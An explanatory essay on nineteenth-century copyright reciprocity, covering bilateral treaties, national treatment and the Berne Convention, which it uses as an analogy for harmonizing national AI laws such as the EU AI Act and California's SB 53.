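# Lessons from Copyright Reciprocity Treaties for Harmonizing AI Rules Across Countries

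## National laws, foreign authors and foreign AI developers

Copyright is the exclusive right to copy and sell a book, a song or another work for a limited time. Each country grants its own copyright, and its law governs only acts within that country, a principle called territoriality. An author whose books sell in forty countries therefore depends on forty statutes, most of them passed by legislatures the author had no part in electing. Since the 1820s, states have dealt with this through treaties, and authors' organizations through contracts with one another. They have done so mostly without a central authority that can make rules binding on states or enforce them.

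Laws on artificial intelligence are in a similar position. They are national or, in Europe, regional, they differ considerably, and no world body oversees them. Experience with copyright may therefore help governments that want their AI rules to fit together. Rules on training AI models with protected works are already part of copyright law, but safety requirements for the most capable models are not, so for them copyright is at best an analogy.

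### The reprint trade

In the 1830s a London publisher who held the copyright in a new novel could sue anyone who reprinted it in London, but not anyone who reprinted it in Paris, because French law gave British books no protection. *Commentary on International Copyright Act 1838* (Deazley, 2008) describes a joint series of British authors that two Parisian publishers, Baudry and Galignani, began in 1831 with a Walter Scott novel. By 1850 the series held nearly 450 titles, including books by Dickens and Thackeray, who were then at the height of their careers. Paris editions sold for between one-half and one-sixth of the British retail price.

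Britain could act against foreign reprints at its own border. A 1739 statute banned the import, for sale, of books first written and printed in Britain and then reprinted abroad. Smugglers ignored the ban, and travellers could lawfully bring copies home for their own use. Deazley repeats a story that Wordsworth went anonymously into a Piccadilly bookshop and asked for the Galignani edition of his own poems, and the bookseller was ready to supply 500 copies, given time. The larger problem was that Paris publishers could sell to readers in every other country, which only French law could stop.

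Foreign authors faced the same barrier in Britain, where protection depended on the place of first publication and not on the author's nationality. In *Clementi v. Walker* (1824) a composer had sold the French rights in a popular tune and tried to keep the English rights for a London publisher. A rival bought a copy in Paris and printed it in London. The composer's publisher lost, and the judge gave economic reasons. Parliament had passed its copyright statutes to encourage British printing, capital and learning, and protecting works first printed abroad might keep them from British readers altogether. Lord Chancellor Brougham took the same view in 1831 and advised foreign authors who wanted protection in Britain to publish there at once. In *D'Almaine v. Boosey* (1835) a French composer had done roughly that, and the court protected the music because the London edition came out a few weeks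 before the Paris one.

These judges saw a problem that recurs throughout the later history. A country that leaves foreign works unprotected gets cheap books and work for its printers at foreigners' expense. If it protects those works without getting protection in return, it gives up the cheap books and its own authors gain nothing abroad. The British government accepted this logic in the International Copyright Act 1838, which offered protection to foreign authors only if their countries protected British authors.

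### The terms of exchange

Suppose two countries, A and B, decide to protect each other's authors. They can do it on several different terms.

Under *formal reciprocity*, country A protects country B's authors under A's law if B protects A's authors under B's law, even if the two laws differ in content. In 1838, British copyright lasted 28 years from publication, or for the author's life if that was longer, while Prussian copyright lasted for the author's life plus thirty years. British authors would therefore have received longer protection in Prussia than Prussian authors would have received in Britain. Prussia broke off talks in 1840, complaining of "only an apparent reciprocity" (quoted in Deazley).

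*Material reciprocity* addresses that complaint. Country A grants country B's authors a particular right only if B grants A's authors an equivalent right. The comparison is made separately for each right, so someone has to decide what counts as equivalent.

Under *national treatment*, each country must give foreigners the same protection as its own nationals, whatever their home country offers. In practice this looks much like formal reciprocity, because a foreign author relies on the local law in both cases. But under formal reciprocity, country A protects B's authors only as long as B gives A's authors some protection. National treatment is a standing duty, and a treaty can impose it on many members at once.

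Under national treatment alone, a country with weak copyright law can protect foreign authors as poorly as it protects its own. *Minimum standards* address this by requiring each treaty member to give authors from other members certain rights, regardless of its domestic law. The Berne Convention of 1886, the main multilateral copyright treaty, combines national treatment with minimum standards.

Two other terms come more from trade and regulation than from copyright. *Harmonization* means making the content of different countries' laws more alike. *Mutual recognition* means that each country accepts the other's tests, certificates or rules as satisfying its own, so a machine that has passed a safety test in country A can be sold in country B without a second test. Mutual recognition is easy to confuse with national treatment but works in nearly the opposite way, because foreigners follow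 their home country's law instead of the host country's.

### A royalty that only one country pays

A hypothetical example shows how much money can depend on whether a royalty covers foreign authors. Country B makes its public libraries pay authors a small royalty for every loan, and country A has no such law. If B's royalty covers A's authors, they earn 20 million dollars a year from loans in B. Readers in A borrow even more of B's books, so if A adopted the same royalty and extended it to foreigners, its libraries would owe B's authors 30 million dollars a year. The example leaves out what A's libraries would pay A's own authors, because that money would stay in the country.

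Under national treatment, B must pay A's authors the 20 million. B's authors get nothing from A and cannot complain under the treaty, since A pays its own authors nothing either. If A adopted the royalty, it would have to pay B's authors 30 million and would receive no more from B than it already does.

Under material reciprocity, B pays A's authors nothing until A has an equivalent royalty that covers B's authors. If A adopts such a royalty, it brings A's authors 20 million from abroad and costs A's libraries 30 million.

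Without a treaty between countries A and B, B's statute alone determines whether A's authors receive royalties in B. If the statute excludes foreigners, much as the British courts excluded works first published abroad, A's authors receive nothing, and A cannot change that by amending its own law. A is equally free to exclude B's authors from any royalty it creates.

| Rule between A and B | A's authors receive from B today | They receive from B if A adopts the royalty | A's libraries then pay B's authors | Change in A's foreign balance |
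|---|---|---|---|---|
| National treatment | 20 | 20 | 30 | −30 |
| Material reciprocity | 0 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| No treaty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Millions of dollars a year.*

If A's authors can earn *x* in B and B's authors can earn *m* in A, adopting the royalty changes A's foreign balance by −*m* under national treatment, by *x* − *m* under material reciprocity, and by zero with no treaty. Of the two treaty rules, material reciprocity always gives A the stronger incentive to adopt the royalty, by exactly *x*, because B withholds that money until A does. But A gains on balance only when *x* is larger than *m*, so a country that mostly imports books can sensibly decline.

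Under national treatment, B also has a reason to hesitate before creating the royalty, because it would pay out 20 million and get nothing back. Material reciprocity removes that worry but leaves A's authors unpaid for as long as A has no royalty of its own. Under a minimum standard, where the treaty itself required the royalty, A would owe B's authors 30 million whatever its domestic law provided. Paying its own authors as well would not increase what A paid abroad, and those authors would presumably notice if foreigners received a royalty and they did not.

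In a real country, the gains and losses fall on different groups. A's authors want the royalty under any of these rules, because they would collect it at home, but A's libraries do not want it. Material reciprocity gives the authors more reason to lobby, because it adds 20 million to what they would gain.

### AI rules in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest statute, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. The Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the EU market, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

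The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties were also due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now puts them at 2 December 2027, and at 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. A shortage of technical standards was one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one standard for the Act by that month.

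The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and the White House wants a light national standard that would displace state laws. Meanwhile, states are passing their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to publish a safety framework. It also protects whistleblowers and creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado, by contrast, replaced its broad 2024 law on high-risk AI with a narrower one.

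China regulates AI through separate instruments, including its Cybersecurity Law and interim measures on generative AI. Chee (2026) reports in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* that services must register before launch if regulators think they could shape public opinion, and that training data must not infringe intellectual property rights. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and rules for particular sectors. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with government policy and carried no fines when it passed.

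### Three meanings of convergence

People who want these regimes to converge may have any of three goals, and a measure can achieve one without advancing the others.

One form of harmonization is adopting the same legal text, and New York's *RAISE Act* is a partial example. Its final form, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, shares some key definitions with California's statute, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, calls other provisions "a marked departure". Common definitions help a company work out whether both laws apply to it, but they do not settle what it must then do. Even identical duties can diverge once two agencies interpret them. New York has given rulemaking power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, so the two states' requirements could diverge later without any change in the statute.

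Countries can also accept each other's rules. Their laws can stay different, as long as a company that satisfies one counts as satisfying the other. Two governments can agree to this through mutual recognition. A legislature can also do it alone, with an equivalence clause that lets a company meet one law by complying with another judged at least as strict. Either way, the accepting state has to trust how the other state enforces its law as well as how it wrote it.

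Finally, companies may behave the same way across countries even if the states agree on nothing. A developer that sells in Europe, California and New York may find it cheaper to run one safety process than three, and would then act the same way under all three laws. Governments can encourage this. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to describe how they have drawn on national standards, international standards and industry best practice, which steers them toward common practices without writing those into the law.

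Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want to go much further in this direction by having every AI system carry a machine-readable file that reports its bias measurements, energy use and data sources in a fixed format. Each country would keep its own legal thresholds and apply them to the same figures. Their closest precedent is the software bill of materials, an inventory of the components inside a program, which became a de facto requirement for suppliers through a US executive order and government purchasing rules, without a treaty.

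The precedent shows that common practice can spread without common law, but it took a very large buyer, a single government, to start it. A truthful file can also still be a poor guide to what the system will do, because, as Wasi and colleagues concede, a model may behave differently on prompts that nobody tried at certification. Bias, energy use and data sources also differ from the catastrophic risks that SB 53 requires developers to assess, and a shared format for those risks would need shared tests first.

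National treatment does not require countries to align their laws, accept each other's rules or offer the same protection in return. In the royalty example, B pays A's authors even though A's libraries still lend for free. National treatment would add little for a foreign AI company, since the AI Act already binds both foreign and European companies that sell in the EU. Such a company's difficulty is having to satisfy several laws at once, and equal treatment under each would not reduce their number.

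## Reciprocity by bilateral treaty, 1827 to 1891

For most of the nineteenth century, a state that wanted its authors protected abroad had to ask foreign governments one at a time. The only copyright concession it could offer in return was to protect the other country's authors within its own borders. Some governments valued this highly, but others had good reason to refuse because their readers relied on cheap foreign books.

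### Prussia's thirty treaties

The German Confederation, founded in 1815, was a league of sovereign states that shared a language and a book trade but had no common copyright law. Its founding act included a non-binding promise that a Federal Assembly would draw up uniform rules against reprinting. When a commission presented a draft in 1819, the states could not agree on how long protection should last. Württemberg wanted six years from publication, Hesse-Darmstadt wanted twenty, and Saxony, home of the Leipzig book fair, wanted a right that never expired. Württemberg's delegate hoped that a short term would protect local reprinters and limit the flow of money to publishers in Saxony and Prussia, according to Kawohl's *Commentary on the Resolution on reciprocal copyright protection within the German Confederation*.

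Austria instead proposed a central authority for the whole Confederation that would grant copyright to works once they had passed censorship. Prussia and most other North German states treated censorship and copyright as separate matters and refused. They may have disliked the censorship more than the central authority, but Austria offered the two only together.

In 1824 the poet Goethe asked the Confederation to protect a planned edition of his works in every member state, free of charge, which gave Prussia a chance to learn each state's position. The Confederation had no constitutional power to grant this, so the states decided one by one, and by 1826 Goethe held 39 privileges, each an exclusive printing right from one ruler. Their terms ranged from twelve years in Württemberg to "for ever" in Schwarzburg-Sondershausen, and Bavaria asked him for 49 guilders. Württemberg and Bavaria made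 clear that they meant to keep their privilege systems, so Prussia gave up on a common law for the time being and turned to bilateral treaties.

Prussia offered to treat another German state's authors and publishers like its own if that state did the same for Prussians. The two states didn't have to agree on a term of protection. Württemberg could keep its privileges as long as Prussians paid no more for them than locals did. Between 1827 and 1829, thirty states accepted, including nearly all the larger ones except Austria. Kawohl adds in *Commentary on copyright treaties between Prussia and several German states (1827)* that Hamburg and Anhalt-Dessau apparently had to issue new ordinances to meet Prussia's expectations.

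A treaty between every pair of *n* states requires *n*(*n* − 1)/2 treaties, which is 741 for the Confederation's 39 states. Prussia's thirty covered about 4 percent of the pairs, and they did not protect a Hamburg publisher whose book someone reprinted in Baden. Ten countries need only 45 treaties, but an eleventh member then has to negotiate ten more. Governments that wanted to accept one another's AI safety tests through bilateral agreements would need just as many.

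Prussia reported on its treaties to the Federal Assembly in 1829 and proposed that all members adopt the same rule. Many states supported this, though Austria did not, and the Assembly agreed only in 1832. From then on, authors and publishers from any member state could claim the same protection against reprinting in another member state as that state's own subjects. The resolution removed the need for the 711 treaties that had not been signed. Prussia's earlier treaties probably made it easier to pass, because most governments had already accepted the principle in their dealings with Prussia.

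Publishers were dissatisfied because they still had to follow different formalities in every state for every book. In 1834 Austria dropped its demand to tie copyright to censorship, and the governments agreed to ban reprinting throughout the Confederation. A resolution of 1837 set a common minimum term of ten years from publication, and a state could request up to twenty more years for particular works. Prussia had wanted protection for the author's life plus thirty years, and it got that in 1845.

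After failing to agree on the content of the law, the German states began with equal treatment under different laws and moved to a common minimum within about a decade. But they had two advantages that most groups of countries lack. The Assembly already existed, and member states either published its resolutions directly as law or passed statutes to carry them out. Many of the same states were also forming a customs union, which began in 1834 under Prussian leadership. Kawohl thinks the customs union probably did more than the 1837 resolution for the German book boom that followed.

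### Britain's offer and Prussia's objection

Britain had no assembly to work through, and its government dropped the idea of a single treaty among many states as impractical because national copyright laws differed too much. The International Copyright Act 1838 instead let the Crown grant protection to books from one country at a time, and revoke it. Protection could last no longer than the term British authors received at home. Foreigners had to register each book and deposit a copy in London.

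No country signed. France never sent an official reply. The American minister in London promised to refer the matter to Washington, and eleven years later the Foreign Office noted that no answer seemed to have come. Prussia did negotiate, but Deazley recounts that it withdrew in 1840, objecting that the reciprocity was merely apparent.

The complaint is easiest to see with a single book. Suppose an author publishes it at 40 and dies at 60.

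| Law | Term | Years of protection for this book |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1838 | 28 years, or the author's life if longer | 28 |
| France, 1838 | Life plus 20 years | 40 |
| Prussia, 1838 | Life plus 30 years | 50 |
| Britain from 1842 | Life plus 7 years, or 42 years if longer | 42 |

Britain offered formal reciprocity, but Prussia wanted something closer to material reciprocity. Prussia's 1837 statute recognized the copyrights of foreigners whose states protected Prussian works to the same degree as Prussia did.

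Translations widened the gap, because the 1838 Act left anyone free to publish an English translation of a foreign book, while Prussian law gave authors a narrow right over translations. Under Prussian law, an author writing in a living language generally had to announce the translation on the title page and publish it within two years. German commentators accepted that far fewer people could read German in England than could read English in Germany, so a German novelist had little to gain in London from a right that covered only the German text.

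Prussia had other complaints. The British ambassador reported in 1843 that Prussian law covered more kinds of work and made it easier to get redress (Kawohl, *Commentary on the copyright convention between Prussia and Britain (1846)*). Britain also charged much higher duties on imported books.

Over the next few years Britain removed or reduced most of these objections. Parliament lengthened the copyright term in 1842. The International Copyright Act 1844 extended the offer beyond books to prints, sculpture, other works of art and the performance of plays and music. A separate statute cut import duties for countries that signed a copyright treaty. Prussia signed on 13 May 1846, and by the end of 1847 Saxony, Brunswick, the Thuringian Union, Hanover and Oldenburg had followed (Deazley, 2008, *Commentary on International Copyright Act 1844*). The Prussian treaty let other members of the German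 customs union join without negotiating a new text.

The Foreign Office encouraged the Prussians to think that they had bargained Britain into a stronger copyright law. The protection for art is better evidence of this than the longer copyright term. Britain offered that protection to foreigners when British law covered engravings and some sculpture but no other art, so domestic lobbying does not easily explain it. The longer term is weak evidence because it came out of a five-year campaign in Parliament on behalf of British authors.

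Prussia also settled for less than equality. Even after 1842 the British term was shorter in most cases, and Britain still gave no right over translations. But the treaty brought commercial benefits. The British duty on German books, once between £2 10s. and £5 per hundredweight, fell to 15 shillings. The Berlin bookseller Adolf Asher calculated that 500 copies of a short brochure cost about 160 thaler to print in London and 61 in Berlin, so German printers expected new orders from English publishers. The lower duty was still ten times the German one. A German explanation at the time was that Britain feared a flood of cheap American editions, because it had promised the United States every trade advantage it gave anyone else (most-favoured-nation treatment).

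Britain introduced translation rights in its next International Copyright Act, in 1852 (Deazley, 2008, *Commentary on International Copyright Act 1852*). In 1855 Britain and Prussia amended their treaty to give authors control over translations for five years. The author had to register the original within three months, reserve the right on the title page, publish at least part of the translation within a year and finish it within three years.

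### Why a country that imports books refuses

France and the United States had a more basic reason than Prussia to turn Britain down. During the debate on the 1838 bill, one member of Parliament predicted that France would refuse because English books sold far better in France than French books did in England. He said Britain would be "greatly the gainers".

The library royalty discussed earlier only moved money between countries, but copyright in books also raises prices. Suppose readers in country A buy a million copies a year of B's books, in competing reprints at 50 cents each, and readers in B buy 100,000 reprints of A's books at the same price. The two governments consider a treaty in which each would give the other's authors the same exclusive right. Each book would then have only one authorized publisher, so its price would rise to 75 cents and sales would fall by a fifth. Assume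 the extra 25 cents goes to the foreign author.

Readers in A now buy 800,000 copies of B's books and pay B's authors an extra 200,000 dollars. The readers who would have bought another 200,000 copies at the old price valued them at between 50 and 75 cents each, on average about 12.5 cents above that price, so they lose 25,000 dollars' worth of benefit. The effects in B are one-tenth as large.

| | Country A | Country B |
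|---|---|---|
| Its authors receive from abroad | +20,000 | +200,000 |
| Its readers pay to foreign authors | −200,000 | −20,000 |
| Loss to readers who stop buying | −25,000 | −2,500 |
| Balance | −205,000 | +177,500 |

*Dollars a year.*

Both countries make the same promise, but A loses 205,000 dollars a year and B gains 177,500. If A's readers bought *M* copies before the treaty and its authors sold *X* copies in B, A's balance is 0.20*X* − 0.225*M*. A breaks even only when its authors sell about an eighth more copies abroad than its readers buy from abroad. If trade were balanced, both countries would lose slightly, because the example leaves out new books that authors write because they expect foreign royalties. Those books are the main argument for copyright, and a government that expected many of them would see the treaty more favourably.

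On these figures, B could not buy A's agreement with cash, since A loses more than B gains. A lower tariff might work better, because it helps publishers in A and makes books cheaper for readers in B. B may therefore give up little by offering it. Britain's lower duty on German books worked somewhat like this.

As with the library royalty, some groups gain and others lose. Each reader loses only a few cents, so most of the lobbying comes from authors and publishers on one side and printers who depend on reprints for their income on the other.

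### France protects foreigners without a treaty

On 28 March 1852, France extended copyright protection to works published abroad without requiring other governments to protect French books in return, which no importer in the example would do. A decree by Louis-Napoléon, then president, made it an offence to reprint such works in France, or to sell or export the reprints. The ban covered reprinting new London novels in Paris, as Baudry and Galignani had done for twenty years. To be protected, foreign authors had to meet the same conditions as authors who published in France.

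The French jurist Alcide Darras, writing in 1887, believed that this generosity transformed France's ability to negotiate treaties. France had obtained only four copyright conventions between 1841 and 1852, when it bargained for reciprocity, and by 1865 it had obtained fifty-seven. Darras wrote that France could now negotiate as "the sovereign of a moral empire", as translated in IPRMENTLAW's *A French Kiss for International Copyright*. The total is so large that it probably includes separate treaties with small German states and perhaps renewals, but the increase is still striking.

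One problem with this explanation is that the decree gave foreign governments less reason, on copyright alone, to sign a treaty. Their authors already had the protection in France that a treaty could once have secured. If the decree increased the number of treaties, it must have done so by example, or by making French requests harder to refuse. The French writer Gochut had predicted something similar in 1839, arguing that only states that stood to gain would accept strict reciprocity, while a good example might move even those that profited from reprinting.

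The dates give Darras some support. Another French commentator, Lucien Bastide, counted twenty agreements between 1852 and 1857. France began its series of commercial treaties only in January 1860, with Britain, so those treaties cannot explain the twenty agreements. But France was already making progress before the decree. Its legislature was debating a convention with Portugal in the summer of 1851, and France signed one with Britain that November. If Bastide's and Darras's counts are comparable, more than thirty of the fifty-seven agreements came after 1857, many probably while France was also negotiating tariffs across Europe.

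Belgium is a useful test because its printers depended largely on reprinting French books and had much to lose. It signed on 22 August 1852, less than five months after the decree. But the Belgian government also expected the convention to open the French market to original Belgian books. Figures printed by the Belgian Chamber of Representatives show Belgian book shipments to France rising from about 209,000 francs in 1853 to more than 700,000 in 1860. Part of this rise was a recovery, since shipments had been about 417,000 francs in 1852. Still, a government could defend a convention to its own printers on the grounds of access to a large market, which it could not do on the grounds of moral example.

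The decree may have helped start the rise, but trade probably caused much of it, especially in the 1860s. Settling the question would require checking which of the fifty-seven treaties came with a tariff concession.

France also risked less by protecting foreign authors first, because it had, by Kawohl's account, the largest trade surplus in cultural goods at the time. In the example above, France resembles country B, which pays foreign authors 20,000 dollars and stands to receive 200,000 if the other side reciprocates. An importer that went first would risk ten times as much.

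### The United States changes its mind

The United States was the clearest case of an importer. From 1790 its statutes protected American authors and left foreign works free for anyone to print. The bibliographer John Carter, quoted in the Kipling Society's *Kipling and the Pirates*, observed that British authors such as Scott and Dickens sold better in America than Longfellow or Emerson did in Britain. American authors petitioned for a change, and Congress had received more than 100 petitions on international copyright by 1875. Barnes, in *Authors, Publishers and Politicians*, blames lobbyists in Congress for defeating repeated attempts at an agreement with Britain.

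The larger American publishers limited competition to reprint foreign works through an informal rule they called trade courtesy. According to a book summary on infojustice, the first publisher to announce an American edition of a foreign work acquired a kind of title to it, which other houses were expected to respect. Some publishers also paid foreign authors. The Boston firm D. C. Heath later said it had paid them the same royalties before the law required it as afterwards.

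In *Does Copyright Piracy Pay?*, the economic historian Zorina Khan (2004) used copyright registrations, book prices, lawsuits and a major publisher's accounts, and concluded that the United States had benefited from piracy. Khan's regressions did not support the usual objection at the time, that cheap foreign books crowded out American ones, according to Copyright Evidence's *Khan (2004)*, a summary of the study. Publishers' profits did not suffer, and Khan found no sign that the lack of international copyright discouraged Americans from becoming writers. Two-thirds of best-selling fiction authors between 1790 and 1829 were foreign, but the American share grew from the 1830s, long before the law changed.

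The 2,658 book prices and the profit figures cover only 1832 to 1858, so they show how the market worked without foreign copyright but not how the 1891 Act affected prices. The finding also concerns only American welfare. British authors bore much of the cost, and Khan leaves the effect on the world as a whole uncertain.

*Copyrighting the Cultural Revolution in China and America* (Khan, 2024) argues that the United States changed its position late in the nineteenth century because it had begun to produce works worth protecting abroad. This fits the importer's calculation, since *X* in the example had grown. American authors may not have been close to breaking even by 1891, though, and the Act that Congress passed suggests that other interests still needed persuading.

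The Act of 3 March 1891 offered copyright to foreigners on two main conditions. First, their country had to give Americans copyright on "substantially the same basis" as its own citizens, or belong to an international agreement on reciprocal copyright that the United States could join if it wished. The president decided whether a country qualified. Second, under a provision known as the manufacturing clause, printers had to set the type for a protected book in the United States, and photographs and lithographs had to be made there. The printers' unions had asked for this clause, which meant that American printers would keep their work even if the authors were British.

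Foreign governments had little trouble meeting the president's test. President Harrison admitted Belgium, France, Britain and Switzerland in *Proclamation 307* on 1 July 1891, the day the Act took effect, citing only "satisfactory official assurances" about their laws. The test required national treatment but not equivalent rights, so a country's copyright did not have to last as long as American copyright or cover the same works. If Congress had required a detailed comparison of statutes, the president could hardly have admitted four countries on the first day.

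The president's decision could, however, determine whether an individual author's work was protected. A German publisher who had acquired the American rights to a painting called *Dolce Far Niente* sued a New Jersey company for selling copies under the title *Sunbeam*. Germany was on the president's list, but the painter was Peruvian, and Peru was not on it. The publisher argued that Peru met the terms of the statute because it belonged to a suitable international agreement. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 1909. Justice McKenna wrote that the proclamation was a condition of the right and not merely a convenient way to prove it. Similarly, if an AI law lets an agency recognize foreign rules as equivalent, a company from a country with good rules could get no benefit from them until the agency recognizes them.

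In 1900 the Senate asked the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to find out how the Act had affected work, production and wages. Wright reported in *Effect of the International Copyright Law in the United States* (1901) that neither the unions nor the publishers could supply usable statistics. Copyright registrations had more than doubled, from 42,798 in 1890 to 97,967 in 1900, but he warned that the book trade had been growing anyway. The separate figures for foreign works, which begin in mid-1895, support the warning, because all of the growth from 1896 to 1900 came from American works. American registrations rose from 63,971 to 89,489 in those years, while foreign ones fell from 8,674 to 8,478.

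Wright then asked for opinions, and 55 of the 70 firms that replied were more or less favourable to the law. But publishers who held exclusive rights had an obvious reason to like them, and Wright did not survey readers. D. C. Heath guessed that the law had raised book prices by 5 to 10 percent. The firm blamed the manufacturing clause in particular, because printing from a second set of English plates would have cost much less than setting the book again in America. Many other publishers wanted Congress to repeal the clause.

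Some of the union officials Wright interviewed said the law had brought printers no real benefit, because only one firm now set each British novel in type, where several might have done so before 1891. The officials also believed that publishers were smuggling in plates from Europe, but they could not give Wright a definite case. If they were right about the typesetting, the clause the unions had insisted on protected them from foreign printers, but the copyright reduced the amount of work at home.

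A treaty that the United States signed with Germany under the Act on 15 January 1892 is still in force, according to Kawohl's *Commentary on the Germany / U.S.A. copyright treaty 1892*, even though both countries now belong to the Berne Convention. The Convention leaves more generous bilateral agreements in place. The treaty promises national treatment without comparing the two countries' copyright terms, so an American work can keep its German copyright after losing its American one. Germany's highest civil court applied the treaty in 1978 to Buster Keaton films from the 1920s that were already free to copy in the United States. In 2003 a court in Frankfurt relied on it to stop a member of Alcoholics Anonymous from publishing his own translations of the organization's main book.

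## National treatment and minimum standards in the Berne Convention

By the early 1880s an author whose books sold across Europe depended on many bilateral treaties, each with its own rules on registration, translation and length of protection. In 1882 Paul Schmidt of the German Publishers' Guild suggested to the International Literary Association that states form a single union for literary property, similar to the new Postal Union. The Association, founded in Paris in 1878 with Victor Hugo as president, drafted a ten-article treaty in 1883, and the Swiss government sent the draft to other governments, as Deazley (2008) recounts in *Commentary on International Copyright Act 1886*.

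The Swiss circular attributed the gaps in existing treaties to differences between national laws. It suggested that countries first adopt one principle, that an author should have the same protection in every country as that country's own nationals. This principle conflicted with no existing treaty, so governments could accept it at once. The Swiss expected regular exchanges among the members to then gradually remove the worst differences between their laws.

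The United States replied that it accepted the principle but saw practical obstacles, namely differing tariffs and the interest that papermakers, type founders, printers and binders all had in where a book was made. Greece, Denmark, Mexico and two other countries declined, either because of the state of their laws or because they had little literature of their own. These replies appear in the official record of the 1884 conference, *Actes de la Conférence internationale pour la protection des droits d'auteur*.

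### The code that Germany asked about

Delegates from twelve countries attended the Berne conference in September 1884, counting Austria, Hungary, Sweden and Norway separately, as the voting rules did. On the first day, the German delegate Reichardt asked whether a uniform code covering all of copyright would be better than a treaty based on national treatment.

Germany did not press hard for a code. When the debate opened the next day, Reichardt himself doubted that work on one could begin, because several governments were absent and others were changing their laws, but he wanted the treaty to name a code as a goal. Aloys d'Orelli, a law professor from Zurich, said that copyright laws reflected each nation's character and were still developing. Louis Ulbach, president of the authors' association and a delegate of France, wanted something that governments could put into practice immediately.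 The Swiss minister Louis Ruchonnet combined these views in a draft resolution. He argued that because national laws differed so much, a code might delay any general agreement for a long time, whereas a union could start now and become more uniform as it developed.

In his opening speech, the conference president, Numa Droz, mentioned a system proposed by some jurists that resembles mutual recognition, in which an author's home law would govern the author's rights in every other country. The delegates chose national treatment instead. When the conference discussed how long protection should last, Ulbach and the French ambassador, Emmanuel Arago, gave a practical reason for national treatment, which was that a judge would not need to know the laws of every foreign country. They lost on duration, and the delegates limited a foreign work's protection to the period it enjoyed at home (comparison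 of terms).

The debate on translation suggests that a demanding code would have attracted few members. France wanted authors to control translations for as long as they controlled the original. Sweden's delegate, Lagerheim, answered that the Scandinavian countries had small populations eager to learn, who needed the literature of larger nations. Germany's delegate, Reichardt, said his country could accept the French rule only if every other country did, and he later warned that adopting it at once might prove a "salto mortale" (a dangerous leap) for the union. Only France, Haiti and Switzerland voted for the rule, while six delegations voted against it and Belgium, Britain and the Netherlands abstained.

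The conference then adopted a weaker rule by six votes to three. An author would control translations for ten years after publishing an authorized one, if that translation appeared in full within three years of the original. The right covered only the languages in which an authorized translation had appeared.

Haiti's delegate, Louis-Joseph Janvier, voted with France on translation but wanted weaker protection for scientific articles. He asked the conference to let anyone reprint them from newspapers and journals, because young countries that did not yet produce their own science needed to learn of new discoveries quickly. He said he had followed German research through French reprints as a medical student in Paris. The conference rejected his proposal by eight votes to one.

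The code survived only as a list of "principles recommended for later unification". The delegates declared that international codification would come sooner or later, and made two nonbinding recommendations to all governments: copyright should last for the author's life plus at least thirty years, and states should move towards giving translation the same protection as reproduction.

### From draft to treaty

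Britain had sent only an observer in 1884. Its Board of Trade feared that joining would require changes to domestic copyright law, which Parliament had repeatedly failed to consolidate. A senior official, Thomas Farrer, wrote of copyright that "in every corner lurks a wasp's nest" (quoted in Deazley). The Board also worried about upsetting negotiations with the United States, a more valuable market for British authors than all of Europe.

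A new British government let its delegates vote at the second conference, in 1885, and they became the strongest supporters of plain national treatment. Whenever countries disagreed about a common rule, the British proposed leaving the matter to national law. The 1884 draft had allowed schoolbooks and scientific works to reproduce extracts, and even short works in full, without the author's permission. Reichardt had said in 1884 that Germany would very probably have to abandon the union if the conference deleted this article. In 1885 the British helped replace it with a clause that left such uses to each country's legislation or to special agreements, but Germany still signed the treaty.

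Governments could only accept or decline the 1885 text. Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Haiti, Italy, Liberia, Spain, Switzerland and Tunisia signed it, with small changes, on 9 September 1886, and it took effect on 5 December 1887. Only six of the twelve countries that had taken part in 1884 signed. Sweden and Norway did not, although the delegates had weakened the translation rule largely to suit countries like them. The concession may still have helped, since both had joined by 1908.

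The Berne Convention connected all ten countries with a single treaty, and a new member only had to notify the Swiss government to take on all the benefits and duties. Connecting today's 182 members through bilateral treaties would require 16,471 of them. Members could still sign separate treaties with each other if these gave authors more extensive rights or did not contradict the Convention.

### What a foreign author can claim

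Authors qualify for protection if they are nationals or residents of a member country, or if they first publish a work in one. Delegates had argued in 1884 about whether to protect authors from outside the union. One German delegate thought it would reward states for staying out, while Ulbach thought that experiencing some of the benefits would encourage those states to join.

Article 5(1) of the current (1971) text gives a qualifying author two kinds of protection in every member country except the work's country of origin, normally where it was first published. The first is national treatment, which gives the author whatever rights the country's laws "do now or may hereafter grant to their nationals". The second is a set of minimum standards, the "rights specially granted" by the Convention. *The International Framework for the Protection of Authors* (Ricketson, 2018) describes how successive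 revisions have lengthened the list of these specially granted rights.

Suppose an author from country A claims protection in country B. B's law covers reproduction but not translation, and B has just created a right that the Convention does not mention.

| Right | In B's own law | Guaranteed by the Convention | A's author can claim it in B | B's author can claim it in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
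| Translation | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The new right | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

If *L* is the set of rights in B's law and *M* is the set that the Convention guarantees, A's author can claim everything in *L* ∪ *M*, while B's author has only *L*. In the last row, the words "may hereafter" prevent B from reserving its new right for its own citizens or offering it to other members in exchange for something, apart from a few exceptions that allow reciprocity.

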